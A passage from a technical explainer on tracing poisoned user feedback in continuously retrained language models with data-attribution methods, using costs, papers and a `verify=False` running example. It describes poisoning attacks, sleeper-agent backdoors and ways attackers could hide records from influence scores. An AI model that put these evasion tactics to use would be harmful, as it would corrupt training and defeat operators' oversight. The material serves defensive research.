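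Each query to a store took at most about 18 minutes, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. But building the store took 68 to 72 hours for OLMo-3-7B on a single H200 graphics processor (GPU), even though the researchers cut every record to 1,024 tokens. For Apertus-70B, it took up to 200 hours on two H200s. Nearly all of that time went to computing gradients, which took about as long regardless of the compression used.

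A company that asks thousands of questions about one finished model can spread the work of computing and storing gradients over all of them. An operator that retrains every few hours has new records to add in every cycle and may have no questions until something goes wrong. LoRIF's larger OLMo store takes about four hours longer to build than LoGra's, and its faster queries would take 46 batches of 1,000 to make up the difference. The operator might still choose LoRIF for the shorter wait after an alarm.

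### One-bit storage

EOGP, a method from Heo and colleagues, chooses which directions to keep based on how the training gradients vary. It then saves only the sign of each coordinate, with one shared scale per layer component. Each coordinate takes one bit instead of sixteen, so the same storage can hold many more coordinates. At 96 KB per record on GPT-2, EOGP predicted the results of retraining better than LoGra or LoRIF did at 1,536 KB.

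For a 32-billion-weight model, each compressed record is about 116 KB. Heo and colleagues couldn't check the scores computed from these records by retraining, so they measured agreement with EK-FAC's uncompressed scores. This is somewhat reassuring because such agreement closely tracked the retraining results on GPT-2, but the comparison can't detect mistakes that EK-FAC also makes.

EOGP also needs matrices that all records share. At this setting they take up 481 GB, which is small compared with a billion-record store but would be eight times the size of a 500,000-record store. Keeping 256 coordinates per component instead of 2,048 cuts the matrices to about 60 GB but loses some accuracy.

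### The cost of one five-hour cycle

Composer provides a rough test of whether these methods could keep up. Cursor has said only that each cycle uses billions of tokens, so assume two billion, in records of 4,000 tokens each. That makes 500,000 records. With $D$ = 65,536 and two bytes per number, the store needs

$$500{,}000\times65{,}536\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx66\ \text{GB}$$

per cycle. At 4.8 cycles a day, this comes to 315 GB. The LoGra test on OLMo-3-7B processed stored gradients at about 2.25 GB per second, a speed at which one cycle's store would take half a minute to search and a whole day's less than two and a half minutes.

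Computing the gradients takes more work. According to Cursor, Composer 2.5 starts from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, only some of the weights process any given token. Cursor doesn't say how many, so assume 32 billion. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token, two to run the model and four to compute the gradient:

$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times(2\times10^{9})\approx3.8\times10^{20}\ \text{operations}.$$

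If a GPU performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, 1,000 GPUs need 16 minutes.

Published measurements support that speed. Heo and colleagues needed 0.247 seconds on one B200 GPU to add a record of about 500 tokens to a store for their 32-billion-weight model. At that rate, Composer's two billion tokens would take 16.5 minutes on 1,000 GPUs. Their model uses all its weights for every token, though. Kimi K2.5 is far larger overall and has to spread its weights over many GPUs, which spend time exchanging data, so it would probably take longer.

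Separate machines could build the store without delaying the update. They would only have to finish one cycle's records before the next batch arrives. Under the same assumptions, about 54 GPUs running continuously could do this, although the newest records might be missing from the store for up to five hours after an alarm.

| Storage method | Per record | Per cycle | Per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
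| $D$ = 65,536, every number saved | 131 KB | 66 GB | 315 GB |
| $D$ = 655,360, every number saved | 1.3 MB | 655 GB | 3.1 TB |
| $D$ = 65,536, rank 1 | 8 KB | 4 GB | 20 GB |
| $D$ = 655,360, rank 1 | 26 KB | 13 GB | 62 GB |

The rank-1 rows assume 64 square tables of equal size. A tenfold increase in $D$ makes the ordinary store ten times larger but the rank-1 store only about three times larger. The 16 minutes barely change, because the operator has to run the model on every record anyway. A full curvature matrix becomes a hundred times larger, and inverting it takes a thousand times as many operations.

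Four thousand tokens per record may be far too low an estimate for an agent. Cursor reports that rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If each rollout is one record of 200,000 tokens, two billion tokens make only 10,000 records, and the store shrinks to 1.3 GB. But the search can then identify only a whole rollout, in which the model may have edited dozens of files. Cutting each record to 1,024 tokens, as the LoRIF paper does, would discard more than 99% of such a rollout, quite possibly including the line with `verify=False`.

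### The overhead of separate gradients

Ordinary training never computes a separate gradient for each record, because it sums over the whole batch. However, a linear layer's gradient for one record depends only on the layer's inputs and the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's outputs, and training already computes both.

Liu and colleagues' dattri-LLM either keeps the inputs and output gradients separate or multiplies them into the full table, whichever takes less computation. It runs on models of up to 110 billion weights with four H200 GPUs. For a 4,096 × 11,008 layer, keeping them separate saves space only for records shorter than about 2,985 tokens.

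An operator can therefore store the gradients during training instead of running the model again afterwards. Nautiyal measured the extra time on an A100 GPU while fine-tuning small added matrices, with the original weights frozen. Saving compressed gradients and curvature statistics added 2.6% to training time for a model with one billion weights and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. LogIX, the standard software for LoGra, added 10.7% and 27.0% on the same models at its fastest setting.

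If the 11.3% overhead held for Composer, filling the store would add less than two minutes to a 16-minute training pass. But Nautiyal couldn't explain why the overhead grew between the two models and didn't test anything larger. Filling the store is also easier with the small added matrices than it would be for an operator that updates all the weights.

### Stored gradients go out of date

A gradient is specific to the checkpoint at which the operator computed it. In the earlier two-answer example, the push from rewarding `verify=False` falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as the attack raises that answer's probability from 2% to 50%. In a real model, the gradient's direction also changes.

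*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) calls the choice of checkpoint an implicit setting whose effect researchers have largely overlooked. The right choice depends on the question. To find out who moved the model towards `verify=False`, the operator needs each record's gradient from when the model trained on it. TracIn requires this old gradient, and the target's gradient must come from the same checkpoint. If an alarm goes off at checkpoint 30, the operator can search the records from checkpoint 10's cycle by loading that checkpoint and computing the target's gradient there.

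Computing one target gradient for each past cycle takes little time, but keeping the checkpoints takes a lot of space. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes per weight takes up 2 TB. Saving every checkpoint would use 9.6 TB a day, about thirty times as much as the gradient store. An operator could save space by keeping only some checkpoints, or only the changes between them.

Even with the right checkpoints, adding up each record's original push leaves out what later training did to it. Under plain gradient descent, the formula analysed in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* multiplies a record's original push by

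$$\prod_{t=t^*+1}^{T-1}\left(I-\eta_t H_t\right),$$

where $t^*$ is the step that used the record, $T$ marks the end of training, and $H_t$ is the curvature at step $t$. In a direction with curvature 4 and a learning rate of 0.01, each later step preserves 96% of the push, so only 1.7% remains after 100 steps. In a direction with no curvature, all of it remains. Two records that pushed the model equally hard can therefore have very different effects by the time of the alarm.

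This correction doesn't remove all the error. Even with a version adapted to the AdamW optimizer, the scores agreed less well with the results of actual retraining when the learning rate was higher or more steps followed the record. On a Llama model with about one billion weights, the correlation fell from 0.665 to 0.276 as the learning rate rose twelvefold. Those experiments cover single training runs, and there is no comparable measurement for a model that an operator keeps deploying and retraining. Since Cursor trains in large batches, each cycle may contain only a few steps, which would reduce the drift between checkpoints.

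Operators could limit the problem by saving gradients at several checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) does this at three points in training where the loss on test data fell substantially, and saves only the final layer's gradients. That may work for a model that learns steadily, but a careful poisoner leaves test performance unchanged, so this rule could easily skip the checkpoints where the poisoned data affected the model.

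Recomputing every old gradient at the newest checkpoint would give current values, but the work grows with the length of the history. At 16 minutes per cycle, 1,000 GPUs would need more than 38 hours to recompute the gradients for thirty days of Composer's records. Within a five-hour cycle, they could recompute only the last 18 cycles, or less than four days of feedback.

Some researchers accept the error. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats every example between two saved checkpoints as if the model had processed it at the earlier one. This is a natural simplification within a single cycle of a feedback loop, because the earlier checkpoint also generated the responses. Nautiyal found that gradients saved during training gave scores about as good as gradients recomputed at the end, but only in a single run and without a significance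 test.

Combining stored and recomputed gradients seems the most practical approach. The operator could save each cycle's gradients, search them all after an alarm, and recompute gradients at the current checkpoint for only the top 1% of records. For thirty days of records, that would take 1,000 GPUs about 23 minutes. This approach works only if the old gradients are accurate enough to put the poisoned records in that 1%.

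The choice of compression also affects how useful a store remains as the model is retrained. Random signs don't depend on the model, so an operator can use the same ones in every cycle. Heo and colleagues fit their directions to the gradients of one fixed checkpoint, and those directions may suit later checkpoints less well. Refitting the final set of directions for the 32-billion-weight model takes 18.4 minutes, not counting the time to compute the gradients. An operator who refits them would also have to keep a set of matrices for each version, since gradients compressed with different directions aren't comparable.

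### Keeping users' records

An operator that wants to trace poisoning has to keep users' prompts, code and reactions along with the gradients, because an influence score is of little use if nobody can read the record behind it. This makes deletion requests harder to handle. Nautiyal's software links each stored gradient to its source file and logs erased records for Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

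Deleting a record and its gradient doesn't remove the record's effect on the weights. Nautiyal offers a quick correction for that effect but warns that it has no formal guarantee. He recommends that operators with strict legal duties also use a certified method. Deletion also limits how far back an operator can trace. An operator that deletes records after a week can't identify the accounts behind an attack that ended two weeks ago.

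## Can feedback be scored while the model is trained on it?

An operator could score each cycle's records during training and drop the harmful ones before they affect the weights, instead of storing gradients to answer questions later. Hu and colleagues built such a filter for reinforcement learning, called Iterative Influence-Based Filtering (IIF).

### Scoring one batch at a time

IIF works with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which alternates between collecting a batch of responses and training on it, usually in several passes. For each response, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better the response did than the model's average response in the same situation.

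IIF scores each record once between collection and training, using the checkpoint that generated the batch. It then discards some of the records with negative scores and trains the model on the rest.

To study one behaviour, the target can be the log-probability of a particular action, as with `verify=False` in the running example. To improve performance in general, Hu and colleagues use

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i\,\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i,\theta),$$

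where $N$ is the number of records in the batch and $\hat A_i$ is the advantage of response $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. Raising $f$ makes better-than-average responses more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. The batch itself supplies the responses and advantages, so the operator needs no separate test data.

In small control tasks, IIF matched ordinary training with 20% to 67% fewer rounds. In one of these tasks, FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and many of the records with the worst scores had an advantage with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. This is encouraging because an attacker who accepts `verify=False` also gives a reward with the wrong sign.

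But dropping every record with a negative score can remove too much. On LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, dropping the worst eighth of these records reduced the number of rounds by 28% on average, while dropping all of them reduced it by only 9%. According to Hu and colleagues, this is probably because the effect of removing many records isn't the sum of their individual effects.

### The ghost dot product

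For a model with 2.7 billion weights, the full gradients of 256 records would take about 1.4 TB at two bytes per weight. To avoid saving them, Hu and colleagues use the ghost dot product, a technique from earlier work by Jiachen Wang and colleagues. It computes the dot product of two gradients without constructing either gradient in full.

For a single token, a linear layer's gradient is a multiplication table of the layer's inputs and output gradients. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

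| | Inputs | Output gradients | Full gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | (3, 6, −1, −2) |
| Target | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1, 2, 1) |

The dot product of the full gradients is 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8. The ghost method multiplies the dot product of the inputs, which is 4, by the dot product of the output gradients, which is 2, and gets the same 8.

A longer text's gradient is the sum of one such table per token, so the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of tokens:

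$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s}(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(b_t\cdot b'_s).$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the inputs and output gradients for token $t$ of the record, and $a'_s$ and $b'_s$ are those for token $s$ of the target. For the earlier 4,096 × 11,008 layer, each pair takes about 15,000 multiplications, whereas filling in one table takes 45 million. The number of pairs grows with the length of the target, so the saving in computation disappears once the target reaches about 3,000 tokens. For a longer target, an operator can compute the target's gradient once and combine it with each record's inputs and output gradients, which still avoids saving a gradient per record.

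The method does not store gradients, so if an alarm later requires a different target, the operator has to process all the records again.

### The detoxification test

Hu and colleagues also used IIF to make GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open language model, less toxic. In each round, the model continued 256 short prompts by 30 tokens each, and a hate-speech classifier supplied the reward. They changed the target function to use only the advantage at the last token, where the classifier's reward arrives. With the original target function, the model was no better than after ordinary training.

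| Seconds per round | With IIF | Ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generating and rating responses | 1.71 | 1.59 |
| Forward pass | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Influence scores | 2.15 | none |
| Optimisation | 40.39 | 85.56 |
| Total | 45.28 | 88.15 |

IIF discarded about half of each batch, which roughly halved the time per round. It also needed about half as many rounds to converge, so the total running time fell to a quarter. The resulting model reached a higher reward than one trained the ordinary way.

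Scoring looks fast here partly because the training was slow. PPO went through each batch four times, one record at a time, and took about 84 milliseconds per record in each pass, while scoring took about 8 milliseconds. The difference between training and scoring time would probably be much smaller for an operator that trains in large batches.

Suppose scoring all the records takes as long as one training pass over them, training makes $E$ passes, and the filter keeps a fraction $k$ of the records. The total work is then equivalent to $1+kE$ full passes, compared with $E$ without filtering. If the filter keeps half the records, the work falls from 4 passes to 3 when training makes four passes, but rises from 1 to 1.5 when training makes only one.

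Even so, an operator like Cursor would probably have time for the extra pass, which would take about 16 minutes by the earlier estimate for Composer. Filtering inside the training loop, as dattri-LLM allows, would make the extra pass unnecessary.

### Two meanings of "without this record"

IIF measures a record's effect on the next update but not on the data that the updated model then generates. A filter that checks one batch at a time would also miss accumulative poisoning, in which the early batches look harmless.

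*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to ask what would have happened without a record. In a replay, the model trains without the record but receives exactly the same later data. In an intervention, the model also trains without the record, but it then collects its own later data.

A replay and an intervention can give opposite signs for a record's effect. Suppose an attacker's acceptance raises the log-probability of `verify=False` by 0.045, as in the earlier example. The model then suggests the setting more often, and four additional honest users reject it, each lowering the log-probability by 0.015. A replay without the acceptance still includes the four rejections, so the acceptance's estimated effect is +0.045. An intervention removes the rejections too, so the estimate is 0.045 − 0.060 = −0.015, meaning the acceptance reduced the behaviour the attacker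 wanted to promote.

An operator looking for attackers would want the replay answer here, because the acceptance did push the model towards insecure code. The operator needs the intervention to predict how the model would behave if the record were deleted.

Rege proves that the signs can differ even for a learner that makes just two choices between two options. In general, for a small change in a record's weight,

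$$\text{intervention effect}=\text{average replay effect}+\sum_{c}\dot Q(c)\,F(c).$$

Here $c$ is a possible sequence of later data, $F(c)$ is the value of the target function after training on it, and $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which that sequence becomes more likely as the record gets more weight. Replays give no information about $\dot Q$. Rege constructs environments with identical results in every possible replay but different intervention effects.

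An operator can still calculate the intervention effect if the model influences later data only through its own responses. The calculation gives more weight to logged responses that the changed model would have been more likely to produce, and less to the others. A coding assistant may nearly meet this condition. It wouldn't if, for example, a worse model led programmers to stop using the assistant for security-related code and the operator didn't know how strong that reaction was.

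The gap between the two answers also shrinks when the learning rate is small and the model doesn't become nearly certain of any choice. Halving the learning rate then cuts the gap to about a quarter. Rege treats methods such as IIF as approximations that follow the changed data for only a short time.

### Following a record through several rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate a record's effect over several rounds. They define it by leave-one-out removal:

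$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta).$$

Let $\theta$ be the final weights, and $\theta_{-z}$ the weights that training would have produced without one use of record $z$, with all later batches collected again. Since $f$ falls as the model improves, a negative $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$ means removing the record would help.

Repeating the training run for every record would take far too long. The estimator, RL-IF, instead follows a small difference in the weights, $\Delta$, from step to step. It starts as $\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$, the change in the weights from removing $z$ from a step with $b$ records. In each later round it develops as

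$$\Delta_j=\Big(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H_j\Big)\Delta_{j-1}+B_j\,\Delta_0,\qquad B_j=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x}\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^{\top}.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the difference after step $j$ of the round, and $\Delta_0$ is the difference at the start of the round, when the model generated the batch. $H_j$ is the sum of the Hessians of the records in the step, $\ell$ is the training loss, and $P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates record $x$.

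The first term, the optimisation effect, describes how later training preserves, shrinks or amplifies the original push, as the correction for out-of-date stored gradients does. The second term is the sampling effect. For each later record $x$, the product of $\nabla\log P(x)$ and $\Delta_0$ measures how much more or less likely the changed model would be to generate $x$, and $\nabla\ell(x)$ gives the direction in which $x$ moves the weights. For instance, if removing an attacker's record makes `verify=False` suggestions rarer, later reactions to those suggestions count for less. In the round that contains $z$, the sampling term is zero because the model has already generated the batch.

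Tracking a separate $\Delta$ for every record would still take too much work. Liu and colleagues instead start from the target's gradient at the end of the last round and apply the same corrections to it in reverse. At each earlier step, they take the dot product of the corrected gradient with the gradients of the records used there. One backward pass scores every record, but it can't begin until the last round is over.

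### When the sampling term matters

The sampling term is often small enough to omit. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from omitting it, relative to a bound on the optimisation effect. If the learning rate starts small and falls in proportion to the number of rounds, the relative error grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

They also compared the scores with the effects of actually removing records in two simulated robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah. For each task, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two rounds of training and retrained 32 times per subset, collecting later data afresh. The first two columns below show how well each method predicted the order of the results. The third shows correlations for removing individual records on FrozenLake, so it isn't directly comparable.

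| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake, single records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 | 0.538 |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 | 0.461 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.687 |

Dropping the sampling term made no difference on the robot tasks but seems to have hurt on FrozenLake, though the standard errors for the two lower figures are about 0.16. FrozenLake had a learning rate fifty times higher and a much flatter loss, so changes in the data had more effect relative to the curvature.

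It is unclear which case a poisoning campaign would resemble. One poisoned record hardly changes what the model generates, but a hundred together may make it suggest `verify=False` much more often, giving the attacker more of these suggestions to accept. Estimating each record's effect separately and adding up the results could miss this.

Correlations of about 0.2 are also weak, explaining only about 4% of the variation in the ranking. That may be enough for a filter that improves training on average, but an operator shouldn't suspend anyone's account because of such a score.

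### RINSE trains first and scores later

Liu and colleagues turned the estimator, without its sampling term, into a filter called RINSE. It first trains the model normally for up to five rounds, stopping early if performance falls. It then scores all the records from those rounds, drops the worst (10% in most tasks), returns to the starting checkpoint and retrains on the rest.

Scoring and retraining in RINSE added between 62% and 128% to the time per round on the control tasks. On Ant, an ordinary round took 19.1 seconds, scoring added 15.9 seconds and retraining added 5.5. RINSE needed on average 43% fewer rollouts to match ordinary training. Overall, it saved time on four of the six tasks but took 3% longer on Ant and 16% longer on FrozenLake.

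For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the researchers shortened the window to two rounds, used an approximation of the curvature that takes less compute, and trained only small added matrices. Each step took about 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training, but RINSE still reached ordinary training's lowest toxicity more than three times as fast. IIF reduced toxicity only slightly faster than ordinary training. It dropped only 10% of the records here, compared with about half in the earlier test, and the batches were smaller. An operator therefore shouldn't count on the fourfold saving.

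For a deployed product, the order of events is a bigger problem than the extra computation. A simulation can collect five rounds of data in seconds, but in a feedback loop, each round's data comes from people using the checkpoint trained on the previous round. The operator therefore has to deploy checkpoints trained on unscreened feedback to get the data that RINSE needs, and five cycles take 25 hours at Cursor's fastest pace.

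A shorter window reduces the delay but also the benefit. When Liu and colleagues varied the window on Ant and HalfCheetah, results improved as it grew to four or five rounds and then levelled off.

A related difficulty is that retraining uses responses from the original series of checkpoints to train a different series, so the data is no longer on-policy. RINSE adds a penalty that limits how far the retrained model can move from its reference checkpoints. An operator could instead use the scores only to decide which accounts to investigate, and collect new feedback on responses from a clean checkpoint.

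### The filter needs to know what to look for

None of these experiments included an attacker. IIF and RINSE were used to increase reward, which in the language-model tests meant making text less toxic. When rewards come from users, an attacker controls part of the measure that the filter uses to score the attacker's own records.

The formula for $f$ makes the problem clear. At the checkpoint that generated the batch, a record's training gradient $g_i$ is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, leaving aside some extra terms that PPO may add. The gradient of $f$ is the average of these, so the score is

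$$g_i\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}g_j,$$

and IIF drops records that pull against the rest of the batch.

In the earlier three-weight example, the gradient is (1.5, −1.5, 0) for an attacker's acceptance of `verify=False` and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for an honest rejection. The table uses those rewards as advantages and shows the scores before dividing by $N$, assuming the other records have no effect in this direction.

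| Batch | Score of each malicious acceptance | Score of each honest rejection | What IIF removes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 acceptances, 600 rejections | −450 | +150 | The poison |
| 100 acceptances, 200 rejections | +150 | −50 | The honest feedback |

The switch happens at three rejections per acceptance, the same ratio at which honest users would cancel the attack without any filter. In this example, IIF removes the poison only when honest users would have outweighed it anyway. Otherwise, it deletes their feedback and strengthens the attack.

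Hu and colleagues say their filter amplifies the improvement that training already achieves. In a simulated driving task, the filter did harm in a round where ordinary training was making the model worse.

An operator could avoid this circularity by computing the target from trusted data, such as ratings by paid testers. But then the scores would reflect only what the testers rated and, like a test suite, would miss anything outside it.

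The alternative is to choose specific target behaviours in advance. With compressed gradients, an operator can check many targets at once, because each additional target adds only one short dot product per record. Reviewing the results takes much longer. If an operator screens 500,000 records against 1,000 targets and inspects the top 0.01% for each, they may have to review up to 50,000 records per cycle. Even with the right target, they may not find the records that caused the behaviour, as Nautiyal's experiment with a planted behaviour showed.

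The scores' usefulness also changes during training. In the driving task, Hu and colleagues tracked which records taught the model to slow down behind another car. At first, the highest-scoring records were those that rewarded slowing down or penalised other actions, regardless of the traffic. Later, the highest-scoring records came from similar traffic situations. Once the behaviour had settled, the scores were mostly noise, so screening for an insecure habit should work best while the model is still learning it.

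### Starting from known bad examples

An operator who can't list every harmful behaviour may still be able to find a few harmful records. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DABUF, a method that uses such records as the target. It ranks the training data by how closely each record's gradient matches the direction of the known harmful records' gradient. The operator then removes the highest-ranked records and retrains.

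They first tried to trace the model's harmful answers directly, but this worked poorly for long answers because most of the words were ordinary and obscured the signal from the harmful ones. They then ran a safety classifier over the training data, which flagged fewer than 200 candidates, and had people confirm which were unsafe. At thirty seconds each, checking 200 candidates takes an hour and forty minutes, which would fit into a five-hour cycle if the rest of the work were quick.

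In one test, Pan and colleagues hid 97 unsafe conversations from the ToxicChat dataset among about 41,700 harmless ones. Of the 100 records that DABUF ranked highest using Llama-3-8B, 51 were unsafe. Wildguard, a classifier built to detect harmful content, found 46. On a second dataset, where the harm was more explicit, Wildguard found slightly more than DABUF. If the operator suspended the accounts behind DABUF's top 100 records in the first test, about half of the suspensions would be mistakes.

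Removing those 100 records reduced the share of harmful test prompts that Llama answered from 93.3% (28 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30). The same procedure worked better with Gemma-2-9B, where the share fell from 90% to 66.7%. The second dataset showed larger drops, from 50% to 5% for Llama and from 100% to 15% for Gemma, though on only 20 prompts.

A test on gender bias more closely resembles an attack that safety classifiers don't recognise. Pan and colleagues added 150 biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and used as the target 50 biased answers from the trained model, which were short enough to need no classifier. The 100 records that DABUF ranked highest included 61 of the biased examples for Llama and 67 for Gemma. After removal and retraining, the gap in how often the model recognised male and female physicians fell from 0.16 to 0.14 for Llama and from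 0.08 to 0.02 for Gemma. Llama's gap without any biased data was 0.04, so most of its bias remained.

DABUF therefore requires the operator to have a few examples of the attack in advance, rather than a full description of it. But someone still has to find those examples or know which bad answers to trace. For `verify=False`, a security scanner might supply the first example. Once an engineer has seen one record, a text search would find the others faster than attribution. Attribution would be more useful if the attacker also promoted other ways of turning off the same check, which a search for `verify=False` would miss.

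Pan and colleagues warn that attackers could manipulate influence scores to hide their records. Their difficulty with long answers suggests one way to do it. DABUF compares only the directions of gradients, so an attacker can lower a record's score by accepting the insecure line as part of a long and otherwise good edit. If the rest of the edit contributes a gradient ten times as large in an unrelated direction, the score falls to about a tenth, but the record still trains the model towards `verify=False` just as strongly.

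## Can an alarm about the model's behaviour start the search?

An alarm can supply the known bad examples that a method like DABUF needs. Suppose a security team notices that the coding assistant now writes `verify=False` in ordinary download scripts. In on-demand tracing, the operator collects examples of this, turns them into a target function, scores recent feedback records against it, and adds up the scores for each account. People then review the accounts with the highest totals.

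Suggested targets for the search should come from the logs. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in a small model by training it to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". He used cosine similarity, the dot product of two gradients after scaling each to length one, to compare the gradient for writing "QZXBT" with possible targets. A target built from the model's actual responses had a similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 across three training runs. When he made a target by placing the word at the start of a reply, the similarity was between −0.11 and 0. An engineer who invents examples of the bad behaviour could therefore send the search in the wrong direction, though Nautiyal tested only one word.

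The operator can sharpen the target by subtracting an acceptable version of each suggestion:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\log\pi(b_i\mid s_i,\theta)-\log\pi(g_i\mid s_i,\theta)\big].$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples, $b_i$ is a logged suggestion with `verify=False`, $g_i$ is the same code without that setting, and $s_i$ is the user's surrounding code. Without the subtraction, any record that taught the model to write download scripts could get a high score.

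The operator also has to decide how far back to search. If the behaviour appeared suddenly within the last 30 checkpoints, a binary search finds where it began in five tests. A slow attack has no such point, so the operator would have to search the whole period over which the behaviour became more frequent.

Tracing on demand takes much less work than screening everything. If one alarm sounds in a month and the attack falls within the last three days, the operator needs to compute gradients for only a tenth of the month's records. Review time drops even more, because people check the highest-scoring records for one observed behaviour instead of for 1,000 guessed behaviours in every cycle.

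Waiting for an alarm before searching saves computation, but users get the poisoned checkpoint until somebody notices. Storing gradients in advance shortens the search, but it uses up most of that saving because the operator has to store new gradients every retraining cycle.

### Searching for groups of records

Early work on this kind of search used image and malware classifiers. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) start from one misclassified input, such as a stop sign with a yellow sticker that the model labels as a speed limit sign. They look for groups of training records because a single poisoned record usually has little effect.

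The method splits the training records into two clusters by their gradients in the model's last layer. It then makes the model approximately unlearn one cluster by training it to give no confident answer on those records while keeping its answers on the rest. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer about the stop sign, the method discards that cluster as not responsible for the error. It repeats this on the remaining records until it can discard no more.

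In one test, the model's loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09; a low loss means the model is confident in that answer. The loss fell to 0.02 after the model unlearned an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it unlearned a poisoned one, so the two clusters were easy to tell apart.

On one GPU, the shortest trace took 2 minutes, for 762 photographs, and the longest took about three and a half hours, for 2.6 million. Spreading the longest trace over five machines cut it to 50 minutes, which would fit into a five-hour cycle. Shan and colleagues say they didn't aim for speed, because forensic work begins after the attack. Tracing an attack on a large language model would take far longer, because each round of unlearning is a training run.

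They also tried influence functions, which found less than 69% of the poison on a small image dataset and hadn't finished after 15 days on a larger one. That was before methods such as LoGra made gradient searches much faster.

### From records to accounts

Operators suspend accounts, so they need a score for each account. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) similarly scores each organisation when several train a shared model without showing each other their data, as hospitals might. The computation runs under encryption and reveals only which organisations look responsible for the behaviour.

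An earlier system, Camel, makes the model approximately unlearn each user's data in turn and checks whether the error disappears. This works poorly when an attacker uses several accounts, because the poisoned data from the other accounts still causes the error.

UTrace avoids unlearning and relies only on gradient similarity. It gives each record $z$ the score

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),\,\nabla\ell(\hat z,\theta_t)\big),$$

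where $\hat z$ is the misclassified input and the sum runs over saved checkpoints. This is the checkpoint version of TracIn with cosine similarity in place of the dot product, so a record gains nothing from having a long gradient. At a given checkpoint, copies of the record in other accounts don't lower its score.

Adding up these scores would penalise people for using the product a lot. Averaging over all of a user's records would let an attacker hide a few poisoned records among many ordinary ones. Rose and colleagues therefore average only the user's $k$ highest scores. The table compares these choices for three invented accounts, with $k$ = 5.

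| Account | Sum | Average | Average of top 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest user, 3,000 records averaging 0.01, top five at 0.15 | 30 | 0.010 | 0.15 |
| Attacker, 10 poisoned records at 0.6 among 990 at zero | 6 | 0.006 | 0.60 |
| Attacker, 1 poisoned record at 0.6 among 49 at zero | 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

The sum ranks the honest user first. The top-five average ranks the attacker with ten poisoned records above the honest user, but the attacker with only one below. An attacker with many accounts could exploit this by submitting only one poisoned record from each. To counter this, the operator could group accounts that share a payment card, a network address or a sign-up date, and score each group as one user.

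Rose and colleagues tested UTrace mainly with ten users, of whom one to four were malicious. They set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors by clean models would cause an innocent user to be accused 0.1% of the time. The table gives the share of malicious users that each method identified on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious user | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one malicious user | Unlearning, four |
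| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets (hidden trigger, wrong labels) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation (wrong labels for similar images) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Sleeper Agent (hidden trigger, correct labels) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Witches' Brew (altered images, correct labels) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |

Accepting `verify=False` is probably closest to the attacks that use wrong labels, where UTrace does better. Unlearning identified all the BadNets attackers but flagged innocent users more often, in up to 2.5% of cases. It also failed against attacks that Rose and colleagues designed to defeat it. After they added random wrong labels to the BadNets poison, it identified 22% of single attackers, while UTrace still identified 99%.

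A consumer product has far more than ten users. If it had a million, a false-accusation rate of 0.1% would put about 1,000 innocent users on the list after every trace.

Preparing the gradients under encryption took 374 hours for CIFAR-10, compared with 696 hours of preparation for Camel. A trace then took less than a minute with the machines on the same local network. These times are for the weaker of two security settings. An operator that can read its own logs needs no encryption and would avoid most of the preparation time.

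### A cheaper search

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compares records with a behaviour using activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, instead of gradients. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, before and after DPO training on 378,341 pairs of answers. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Nobody had planted this behaviour. Many of the responsible pairs marked a harmful answer as better than a refusal.

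To describe the change, Xiao and Aranguri feed the earlier model a prompt with the new, harmful response and then with the old refusal. They average the activations over each response and subtract one average from the other:

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_{\text{new}})-\bar a(p,r_{\text{old}}).$$

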